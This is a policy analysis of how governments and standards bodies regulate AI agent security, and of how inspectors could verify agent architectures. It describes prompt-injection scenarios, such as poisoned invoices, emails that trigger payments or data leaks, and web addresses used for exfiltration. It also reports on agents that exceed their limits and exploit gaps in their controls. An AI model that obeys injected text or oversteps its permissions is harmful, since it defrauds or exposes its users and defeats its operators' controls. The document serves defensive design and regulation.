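*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released in May 2026, gives some of the most detailed official advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It lists more than 100 recommended practices for those who design, develop, deploy and operate agents.

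In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions under the trusted agent's name, so nothing looks wrong.

Several of the practices would limit this kind of damage by changing how the agent's parts connect. The agencies recommend separating duties by defining "roles, such as 'Orchestrator', 'Reader' and 'Actuator'", with clear boundaries between them. They don't define the three roles, but the names suggest a split like the one in CaMeL. In the procurement example, the Reader would extract the amount and account number from a supplier's invoice, the Orchestrator would decide what to do next, and the Actuator would make the payment.

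How well this works depends on what the Reader can pass on. If it can send free text, the Orchestrator may follow an instruction hidden in the invoice, much as the messaging agent did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration. The agencies recommend strict boundaries wherever one agent hands work to another, but they don't specify what information may cross them. A company could give three components the right names, send every email through all of them, and plausibly claim to have followed the advice.

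Other items are closer to being usable as rules:

| Advice | How precise it is | What a drafter would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may use only approved tools and versions | Fairly precise | Who approves a tool, and on what grounds |
| Agents may not change their own privileges | Precise | Whether an agent may give up privileges or pass them on |
| Agents may not write to logs | Precise | Which logs count, and what records the agent's actions |
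| Designers or operators decide when a person must approve an action | Fairly precise | A list of actions that always need approval |
| Separate roles for planning, reading and acting | Vague | What information may pass between the roles |
| Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | Vague | A definition of low risk |

The rule about logs is the easiest to adopt. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. If the operating system had denied it write access to the logs, the deletion would have failed however reasonable the request sounded. Companies have set permissions like these on ordinary software for decades.

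The rule about privileges needs more careful drafting. The agencies would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges or starting unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The wording leaves unclear whether that exception covers only delegation or also lets an agent change its own privileges if the change expires and is recorded. A complete ban on such changes would go too far, because it would outlaw systems like Progent that automatically shrink an agent's permissions as a task proceeds. A legislator would do better to prohibit only changes that expand an agent's privileges.

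Some of the advice is unsuitable for a rule because it relies on the model's judgement. The agencies want agents to "consider the trust level of data sources", and they recommend filters that look for malicious instructions. Both may well help developers, but persistent attackers have beaten most published filters. The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. If the agents use the same model and read the same poisoned email, they may all make the same mistake, so a rule would have to require some independence between them.

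The strictest recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Few organisations seem likely to follow it. The agencies themselves note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and ordinary subscribers can now buy agents that read their email and shop for them. The recommendation nevertheless remained in the Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), after a revision in September. If it became law, it would prohibit a large part of the current market. The agencies never say exactly which tasks count as low-risk, but they do recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which could be the start of a definition.

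The agencies also write in the guidance that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If they are right, a regulator would struggle to enforce a performance rule, which is an argument for design rules, although the agencies don't make it. But the same weaknesses make it hard to know which of the 100 practices are worth requiring, and the agencies give no figures on how much any of them helps.

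### NIST gathers evidence

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, has been working on agents in 2026 but has not yet finished a standard for them. It began in January with a request for information, which gave the public until 9 March to reply (Federal Register, 2026). NIST asked, among other things, how to constrain and monitor an agent's access to other systems, and said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines (NIST, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*).

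NIST's request for information on securing AI agents drew more than 80 substantive replies, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Respondents disagreed about how prescriptive NIST should be. Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) called for minimum engineering requirements in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. They saw great potential for agents in the federal government but warned against deploying them without considering the dangers. Industry asked for "technology-neutral, and risk-based guidance", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The Technology Policy Institute's first lesson from the filings was that NIST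 should extend its existing rules rather than build a new regime.

These positions are closer than they sound. NIST's existing catalogue of security controls already includes least privilege, so an engineering minimum for agents could be a more exact version of that control. "Technology-neutral" guidance could also include a rule about payments, as long as the rule didn't name a product or protocol. The main disagreement is about whether any such minimum should be compulsory, and NIST has no power to impose one on private companies.

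In February NIST started a broader programme. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the programme's guidelines as voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that NIST's frameworks nevertheless often influence purchasing rules and what supervisors expect of regulated firms such as banks.

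### Control overlays

NIST's control overlays are the part of its work most likely to bind anyone. Federal agencies must already protect their systems with controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. Many of these controls leave blanks for an agency to fill in, such as how often to review users' access. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, modifying them and filling in the blanks.

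An overlay for agents could therefore turn "least privilege" into specific rules. It might prohibit an agent that reads email from outside the agency from holding permission to send files, or require the agent's credentials to expire at the end of each task. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents that work together.

Neither overlay exists yet, and both were still listed as proposals when NIST updated its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026. The only detailed text it had released by then was an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applications or recommends products. The project's new name comes from an executive order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new name does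 not change what the overlays would cover.

### Who an agent is, and what it may do

NIST has made more visible progress on identity. A company cannot give an agent narrow permissions if its systems can't tell the agent from the employee who uses it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed building a working example from commercial products and publishing a guide to it. The example would cover agents inside a company, but not agents from untrusted outside sources.

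Their plan includes tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, and using that history to decide what the agent may do. CaMeL and FIDES, which the paper doesn't mention, do this with labels. If a NIST guide included the technique, a regulator could more easily call it established practice. But Booth and colleagues mostly asked questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions may be unpredictable when a company deploys it, and which controls could limit the damage after a prompt injection.

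The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE is the NIST centre that runs the project. Its page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more, but has no project description yet.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post based partly on those comments, identifies two mistakes companies make. Many people let agents use their personal passwords, so nobody can later tell whether the person or the agent acted. Others give agents permanent keys, which work for anyone who steals them. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for, and short-lived credentials limited to the task.

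A rule that no agent may use its owner's password would be nearly as clear as Britain's ban on shared default passwords. It looks feasible inside companies, where the necessary protocols already exist. It would be harder to apply to consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots, because they have to use websites built for people. NIST says that work on credentials linking a consumer's agent to its owner is still at an early stage. A ban covering consumer agents today would therefore stop them from using many websites.

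The same post weakens one of the six agencies' main recommendations, human approval at many points. NIST warns that too many requests make people careless, and mentions "flight plans" as one alternative, in which the user would approve a whole course of action at the start. This resembles CaMeL's practice of fixing the program before the agent reads anything. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

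### When the agent itself is the problem

Most of this advice assumes an outside attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, covers agents that exceed their limits without being told to. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. They class an action caused by prompt injection as "instructed", because an attacker asked for it, so it is not the kind of incident they aim to prevent.

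The recommended architecture is nonetheless very similar. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, let it contact only listed network addresses where possible, and send its traffic through a monitored gateway. They should discard each computing environment after one use, so that an agent cannot leave anything behind for the next agent. They should also be able to stop an agent quickly. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these controls.

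Two different worries therefore lead to much the same restrictions. This strengthens the case for an architecture rule, since a network limit is useful whether a malicious email or the agent's own pursuit of its task prompts it to contact an unfamiliar server. These practices are also voluntary.

NIST's latest contribution is a draft report, released on 9 November, that classifies attacks on agent systems and the corresponding defences (NIST, 2026). Comments are due by 18 December. A rule about "untrusted text" needs an agreed meaning for the phrase, so a shared vocabulary is useful even though it will not secure anything by itself. Advocates of a memory-safety standard found that their own terms needed agreed meanings too.

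### The EU regulates uses, not architectures

The European Union's AI Act is the most important binding law on AI agents, though it never mentions them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that its drafters chose a definition of "AI system" broad enough to still apply as technology changes. Agents easily fit that definition. The Act's requirements for an agent depend on where it is used, what it does and whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on how its developer built it.

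An agent that screens job applicants is "high-risk" and must meet the Act's full set of requirements, while a customer service agent built the same way mainly has to make clear that it is an AI. Nannini and colleagues also consider an accounting agent that reads invoices, sends them for approval and triggers payment. It becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, but apparently not just because it can move money. The Act's security requirements for high-risk systems would therefore miss many of the agents for which a payment rule matters most.

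Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, including through inputs designed to make the model fail. This is a vague performance rule. Like New Zealand's old requirement that walls prevent "undue dampness", it sets a sensible goal but provides no way to tell whether a product has met it.

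Two other articles are closer to design rules. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Developers have to build both features into the product, but the Act doesn't specify how. Breaching the high-risk requirements can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

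### A standard that could name a design

Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that its method meets the law. A harmonised standard resembles the deemed-to-satisfy designs in a performance-based building code.

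The draft standard relevant to agents is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. Its scope includes where a system should enforce an agent's privileges. Nannini and colleagues favour enforcing minimal privileges outside the generative model, which in practice means setting limits in the harness instead of in written instructions to the model. A standard that required this would in effect require a particular architecture, and for high-risk systems it would carry legal weight.

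It is too early to count on this. The working draft was confidential, so Nannini and colleagues reasoned from what Article 15 would logically require rather than quoting the text. Their argument is persuasive, since it is hard to see how a standard could make a tool-using agent resilient without addressing its permissions. But a committee could address them with a sentence about "appropriate access controls" without changing what developers have to do. The Future Society, a research organisation that Nannini and colleagues cite, concluded that the standards would probably not deal fully with the risks from agents. The main surveys of attacks on agents also appeared too late to be used in drafting the version they examined.

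The timetable has slipped as well. In early 2026, prEN 18282 had not yet opened for comment by national bodies and the public. CEN and CENELEC planned to skip a later vote on the most delayed drafts and aimed to finish by the end of the year. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay because the standards were not ready. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into products the EU already regulates.

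Checks may also be light, because for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the Act lets providers assess their own systems before putting them on the market. National authorities can investigate afterwards, and a precise standard would help them do so. Unlike a building department, though, they would not routinely inspect each design beforehand.

### Agents that change after approval

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. That conclusion could affect architecture sooner than any standard does.

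A recruitment agent might keep notes on which candidates managers chose to interview, and use those notes to rank the next group. Even if its developer never changes the model or the code, after six months the agent may rank people quite differently from the version the developer assessed, and may reproduce the managers' prejudices. Under the Act, a change that the original assessment didn't foresee can count as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance, and the system then needs a new assessment. If nobody recorded what the agent stored and when, the developer cannot tell whether a substantial modification has occurred.

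No court or regulator is publicly known to have endorsed this reading, and the words "untraceable" and "high-risk" both narrow it. An agent can still learn from experience if its developer planned for the learning and can follow it. But an agent that freely rewrites its own memory would be much harder to defend than one whose developer keeps each addition to memory as a dated entry, limits which entries affect decisions, and can restore an earlier version when something goes wrong.

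Their advice to developers starts with an inventory of every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They consider this more important than classifying the agent's architecture. A regulator writing an architecture rule would need the same inventory, because determining whether untrusted text can trigger a payment requires knowing every source of text the agent reads and every way it can pay.

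### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also apply to the invoice-paying agent, on which the AI Act places few requirements. It covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they use AI. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026.

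The Act requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks and, where relevant, to give it properties such as secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, a limited attack surface (as few openings for an attacker as possible) and measures that reduce the damage from an incident. These rules mix management and performance requirements, but several of the properties concern how the product is built. An installed assistant that comes with every tool enabled, and lets any incoming email trigger any of them, would be hard to reconcile with secure defaults and a limited attack surface.

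A manufacturer could still dispute this, since the Act does not mention prompt injection or specify which tools should start switched off. Standards are again supposed to help, and Nannini and colleagues report that ETSI, another European standards body, is writing seventeen for particular kinds of product, including operating systems, browsers and firewalls. The browser standard could matter because some agents work inside a browser, but a standard for agents themselves would be more useful.

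The law also leaves out some online services. It covers remote processing that a product needs to work, such as the servers behind a phone app, but generally not an agent that people use only through a website. Two assistants with the same model, tools and weaknesses could therefore have different obligations because only one comes with an app.

If an agent is both a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act and a high-risk AI system, meeting that act's essential requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. A good standard written for either law could therefore help developers comply with both. Breaching the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

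### American state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on the companies that train the most powerful models. All three laws are mainly management-based.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

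New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

None of these laws requires a company to separate reading from acting or to limit an agent's tools. They also target much larger harms than an email assistant paying a forged invoice. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. And a small company that connects somebody else's model to its customers' bank accounts is not a frontier developer.

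The laws could still make an architecture mandatory for a company that publicly committed to it. California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a company that promised in its framework to run its most capable agents only in sandboxes with restricted network access would be legally required to do so. An auditor could then compare the promise with the company's systems. But the company writes the promise, and a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise something less specific.

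### Singapore's framework and Korea's law

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment, to make particular people responsible for it, to apply technical controls and tests, and to inform and train users. It also recommends checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially one that would be hard to reverse.

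Singapore's guidance is close to the six agencies' advice, but it puts more emphasis on deciding whether a task suits an agent and on whether human supervision works. Singapore recognises that people may come to trust a system that has usually been right. Both documents leave the organisation to decide where to set most of the limits.

Unlike Singapore's approach, South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect the same month, is legally binding, but it has less relevant detail. Like the EU's law, it attaches the heavier duties to sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending, and does not prescribe how to build an agent.

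### One insecure assistant under all of these rules

The same division appears across most of the other instruments:

| Instrument | Does it bind? | What it mainly specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | No | Designs and processes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's October practices | No | Designs and processes |
| NIST's agent overlays | Not yet written; could guide federal agencies | Probably designs and processes |
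| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties delayed | Results and processes, plus logging and a means of stopping the system |
| prEN 18282 | Optional, but would create a presumption of compliance once cited | Possibly designs |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Results and processes, with some design features |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large frontier developers | Processes and reports |
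| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Processes, reports and audits |
| Singapore's framework | No | Designs and processes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, with heavier duties for sensitive uses | Processes and transparency |

Suppose a small company sells an email assistant that can pay invoices, and any stranger's message can trigger a payment. The assistant goes against the six agencies' advice in several ways, but the company can ignore it. The three state laws do not cover this kind of company. In Europe the assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 15 probably does not apply.

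The Cyber Resilience Act offers the best chance of stopping the sale, but only from December 2027 and only if the assistant counts as a product. Even then, an authority would have to persuade a court that an unrestricted payment tool is an insecure default, and no standard defines it as one. An American agency could refuse to buy the assistant or write a payment restriction into its contract, but that would not protect anyone else. Customers might sue under ordinary contract or negligence law, but only after losing money.

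## How an inspector could check an agent's architecture

None of the laws described above defines an insecure email assistant precisely enough for an inspector to recognise one. A regulator could, for example, require that text from outside the organisation not determine the recipient or content of an outgoing message without approval. An inspector would need a more exact version of this rule, and then several kinds of evidence to check whether an assistant complies.

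### Three jobs for an email assistant

Suppose an employee gives the assistant three jobs:

- Send the new price list to Dana, a customer.
- Summarise this week's supplier emails and send the summary to the company's outside accountant.
- Answer the customer who asked about a late delivery.

The employee chose both the recipient and the file for the price list, so the assistant can send it without approval. The employee chose to send the summary to the accountant, but the suppliers' text determines most of its content. In the reply about the late delivery, both the address and the question come from the customer's email. Taken literally, the rule requires approval for the summary and the reply, which are the jobs most worth handing to an assistant.

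### The rule as an information-flow property

Security researchers would call the literal reading non-interference, which means that changing certain inputs never changes certain outputs. Imagine running the assistant twice with the same request, the same company data and the same random choices by the model, but with different emails from outsiders. Non-interference holds if both runs send the same unapproved messages to the same people. Let M(t, u) be the unapproved messages that the assistant sends when its trusted inputs are t and the outside text is u. The rule then requires

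M(t, u) = M(t, u′)

for every t and every pair of outside texts u and u′, including emails that nobody has written yet.

The price list passes. The summary and the reply fail even if every email is honest, because both should change when the question changes.

Costa and colleagues describe a looser policy for sending messages. The decision to send and the choice of recipient must come from trusted sources, but the message body may draw on untrusted text. Under this policy, the accountant's summary would need no approval. The reply to the customer would still need approval, unless the rule treated the request to answer that customer as approval of the customer's address.

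*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys instructions in outside text. The agent fails the test only if an injection reveals something that no email could have extracted from the reference version. Suppose a user has authorised an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger who injects the instruction "send your calendar" gains nothing, because an ordinary meeting request would have worked too. The assistant does fail if an injection extracts a password reset code, because the reference version would never send one.

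This standard suits replies better than non-interference does, but it covers leaks but not false statements in a message. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the comparison to integrity, which concerns what an attacker can make an agent do. Dongol's method also needs a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it does not apply to agents that choose each action after seeing the previous result. A harness that blocked every message would pass, so an inspector would have to check separately that the assistant still works.

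The word "approval" also needs a definition. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, which allows the assistant to send one email. Before the reply goes out, an injection makes the assistant send a message containing private data. That uses up the approval, so the user's reply is blocked. Requiring approval of the exact recipient and text prevents this.

### Documents and code

For any version of the rule, the inspector would need evidence at four levels:

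| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Design | Every source of outside text, every way a message can leave, and where software checks it |
| Code | The harness and the checking software, including any route around the check |
| Configuration | The customer's tools, permissions, trust labels and approval settings |
| Live operation | Which software is running now, and what it has sent |

Document review is the cheapest method, and it can reveal a design that would fail even if the developers built it perfectly. For example, the harness might switch off the email tool so that an injection cannot use it. If the design switches the tool off only after the assistant has read a stranger's email, the inspector can reject it, because an injection in that email could make the assistant send a message before the tool is off.

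Dongol lists seven conditions that a real product must meet before the proofs apply to it. They would make a good checklist:

1. Trusted software carries out the plan, so the model cannot skip or change a step.
2. The model can reach tools and outside text only through the checking software, which handles one request at a time.
3. Outside text reaches the model only after that software has allowed it.
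4. A blocked request has no effect that an attacker can see.
5. The attacker cannot observe the agent's internal steps. Showing the user a draft must not load an image from the attacker's server, for example.
6. A new session clears everything the model has kept from outside text.
7. Outsiders cannot write to any source that the system treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts strangers' invitations does not qualify.

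An assistant that carries memories of old emails into new sessions does not meet these conditions, and neither does a browser that bypasses the checking software. The remembered emails can also make an agent's behaviour drift.

Code analysis can show whether the developer built what the documents describe. An inspector with the source code can find every instruction that contacts a mail server and trace whether each one goes through the check. This can establish that the code contains no other route to the server, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs may create one later. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) acknowledge that the boundary around the checker in *Agenra*, their policy language and checking program for agents, does not isolate arbitrary Python code. For an agent that can run such code, the inspector would also need to examine the sandbox.

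### Proving that the check works

The software that decides whether a message may leave can be small enough for formal verification. Engineers write a mathematical proof about the program, and a proof checker confirms every step. The proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody tested.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, used this method for Cedar, its open-source language for writing permissions. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the engineers first wrote a simple model of the software. They proved that the model refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding something always overrides one allowing it. Customers run separate code, written in Rust, which is about nine times as long as the model. To check that the two agree, the engineers feed both millions of random requests and compare the answers.

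Attempting the proofs uncovered four bugs, and testing uncovered another 21. Six of those 21 turned up in a test of the parser, which reads the written rules. The engineers had not modelled the parser, so the proofs did not cover it. A certificate that said only "formally verified" would not show which parts the proofs covered.

In *Agenra*, the checker that makes the decisions is the proved code itself. The proof does not cover the Python code that passes requests to the checker, the labels on data or the behaviour of the tools. If someone tampers with the company directory, the checker may follow its rules correctly and still approve an email to the wrong address. It can confirm that an approval exists, but not that the person who gave it judged well. It also cannot enforce a rule that the policy's author left out.

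A proof also depends on what it assumes an attacker can see. Dongol's version with approval of the exact message is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but not against one who can also time them, because the timing can reveal whether a secret matches the approved reply. The proofs and definitions run to about 31,600 lines, but the 25 agents they cover are small examples, not products.

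For the hypothetical rule, formal verification could show that the checker never releases an unapproved message to a recipient labeled "outside", but not that the recipient was labeled correctly.

### Conformance tests and attack tests

A conformance test checks whether the assembled product behaves as documented. The inspector can send a forbidden request straight to the harness, without first fooling the model, and see whether the harness blocks it. The inspector can also run the same job with two different outside emails and compare the recipients.

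*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a test of an agent that could read classified files and send email. An attack succeeded in all five trials when the agent had only a written instruction not to leak information. It failed in all five trials under each of two enforced policies. Five trials per setup are enough to show that enforcement made a difference, but too few to find rare gaps.

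Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an accredited American laboratory, writes in *SoK*, a study of security certification, that a correct refusal is harder to document than a success. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed but not why. Similarly, if an agent doesn't send a forbidden email, the mail server may have been down or the model may have ignored the attack. To confirm that the architecture blocked the email, the inspector needs a record of which rule did so.

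Attack testing alone is weak evidence because the rule applies to every possible outside text. If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000). But that assumes future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defeated most of the 12 published defences mentioned earlier, and they did not resemble the attacks those defences were originally tested against.

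A performance rule such as "fewer than 1% of attacks may succeed" would mostly measure resistance to the attacks in the test. The result would depend on the testers' skill, time and budget, so two competent laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same product. Attack testing is still worth doing, because a single successful attack proves that a gap exists.

### Logs

Logs are evidence of what the assistant did after approval. For each outgoing message, the inspector would want the exact text, the recipient, the source of the address, the rule that allowed the message and any approval. Tallam proposes records that reveal tampering and that, even if some are missing, still let an inspector narrow down what the agent could have done.

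The inspector should also compare the agent's log with the mail server's records. If a message from the agent appears only in the mail server's records, it left by a route that the check does not cover. Logs can prove a breach this way, but a year of clean logs may only mean that nobody attacked the agent.

### Remote attestation

An inspector who has approved one version of an online assistant cannot see which version the company's servers are running today. Remote attestation, a hardware-backed cryptographic report of which software a machine is running, can answer that question:

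1. The inspector calculates a hash of the approved program. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The company's server loads the program into a protected area that the company cannot secretly modify. The hardware or its built-in software calculates the hash of whatever the server loaded.
3. The inspector sends a new random number, so that the company cannot reuse an old report.
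4. The machine produces a report containing the hash and the random number, and signs it with a key that the company cannot copy.
5. The inspector checks the signature using a certificate from the hardware maker or cloud provider, then compares the two hashes.

Whoever checks the report can pass the result to others. *RFC 9334*, a description of attestation for internet engineers by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a bank's system that refuses to deal with machines not known to be in a good state. A company's mail server could refuse messages from an assistant that lacks a valid report.

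*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, that let users verify that a particular safety filter had run before they received a reply. The system detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the report or the reply. Running the filter and generating replies took 25 to 38% longer, and the server cost about 18 times as much, though still only 19 cents an hour.

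A valid report does not show that the software works well. One of the filters caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the report would have been just as valid if the filter had caught none. Similarly, if the approved checking program loads a bad security policy that allows email to anyone, the program's hash still matches and the signature is still genuine, but the assistant can break the hypothetical rule with every reply.

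*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) includes the agent's policy in the report, so an inspector could tell whether a company had replaced the approved policy. Someone would still have to judge whether the policy was sensible. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) goes further and attests whether an agent's actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job, but someone would have to judge those limits too. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe attested systems as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

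The evidence is also only as trustworthy as the hardware and its maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on an up-to-date list of approved software.

### Where the comparison with a compiler breaks down

Developers who use Rust ship the same program that the compiler checked. An agent has no equivalent final build because people keep changing important parts of it after approval.

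Users can add tools after an inspection. For example, an assistant might pass with one email tool, and then an employee might connect a document-sharing service that emails everyone who receives access to a file. An attacker could then send the assistant a malicious email that makes it share a file with an address the attacker chose. The service would email that address without the assistant using its email tool.

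Developers also swap models, and any safeguard that relied on the old model's judgement then needs retesting. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that refuses to run an agent if its model, listed tools or standing instructions differ from the approved versions. So far the system is only a simulation, and it does not repeat these checks on other agents that later receive the request.

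People write security policies by hand, often separately for each company, and make mistakes. In AWS's agent service, customers can describe a rule in ordinary English, and a language model translates it into the policy language Cedar. Software then analyses the translated rule mathematically. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a mistake this analysis catches, a rule that allows a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which means every order. The analysis can also show that an edit that looks stricter allows more, but it cannot determine whether the author intended that.

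Even a careful policy can easily miss something. In *Agenra*, a sample policy lets an agent send Alice the public parts of a private report, provided the text comes from an approved step that removes confidential details. But an attacker's document can go through the same step, and the policy then allows the agent to send the result to Alice. To prevent this, the policy must also check which document entered the step. Without that check, outside text could still determine the content of a message, which the hypothetical rule forbids.

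A system can also follow the required pattern but lose its protection through one broad permission. An assistant might separate planning from reading, as CaMeL does, but have a policy that lets it open any web address, including one taken from an email. Because a web address can carry private data out, this permission also lets the assistant send messages. An inspector who checked only for two separate models would approve the assistant.

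### Certifying one layer and reusing it

Supporters of an architecture rule might reply that thousands of companies could use the same small enforcement layer. A laboratory would examine it thoroughly once, and inspectors would then check only how each company had set it up.

AWS already sells something like this. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March a product that runs outside the agent's code and checks each tool call against the customer's policies. It blocks all calls by default, but covers only those that go through AWS's gateway. Cedar, the product's policy language, evaluates each request without using earlier ones, whereas the hypothetical rule depends on what the agent has already read. A certified layer would therefore also need software that tracks where text came from, as FIDES does.

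Under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, an accredited laboratory evaluates a product, a national body reviews the work, and more than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate. *sec-certs* (2023), an automated analysis of these certificates, offers some evidence that the content of the requirements matters, because it found that certain security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. But this correlation may exist only because more careful manufacturers choose stricter requirements.

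Researchers have also found critical flaws in products certified at high levels, which is less surprising given how little a certificate covers. Patel explains that it applies to one version of a product in one configuration, and that the manufacturer proposes what to include. A certificate can leave out the features customers use most, or depend on another system to verify users' identities. The maker of an agent's enforcement layer could similarly get the checker certified but leave the labels, tools and approvals to the customer.

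Evaluations often take months or years. According to FCW's *GAO* (2006), Congress's auditors found in 2006 no evidence that the scheme improved security, and products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. These delays would matter less for a small layer that rarely changed than for a complete agent.

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the IBM 4758, a device that protected banks' cryptographic keys. Its tamper-resistant hardware had the highest certification available, but the certificate did not cover the software that enforced the banks' rules about keys. Researchers found a way to extract keys through that software without breaking into the hardware. An agent's enforcement layer could fail in much the same way if it were certified but its policy were carelessly written.

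The scanners that check online shops accepting card payments have a similar problem. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) describes how researchers tested these scanners with a deliberately flawed website. They fixed only as many flaws as certification required, and the site passed with the others still in place.

Under Common Criteria, the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Governments can revoke a laboratory's licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no government that had done so.

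Common Criteria covers only design certification. Murdoch and colleagues recommend returning to the three kinds of certification distinguished in a 1970 American defence report. Design certification covers the product, installation certification covers how an organisation has set it up, and recertification repeats the work when circumstances change.

For agents, inspecting each installation would probably cost more than evaluating the enforcement layer itself. Patel puts the cost of a Common Criteria evaluation in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. If evaluating an enforcement layer cost $300,000 and 10,000 companies used it, the evaluation would cost $30 per company. If an inspector's visit cost $1,000, visiting all 10,000 companies would cost $10 million.

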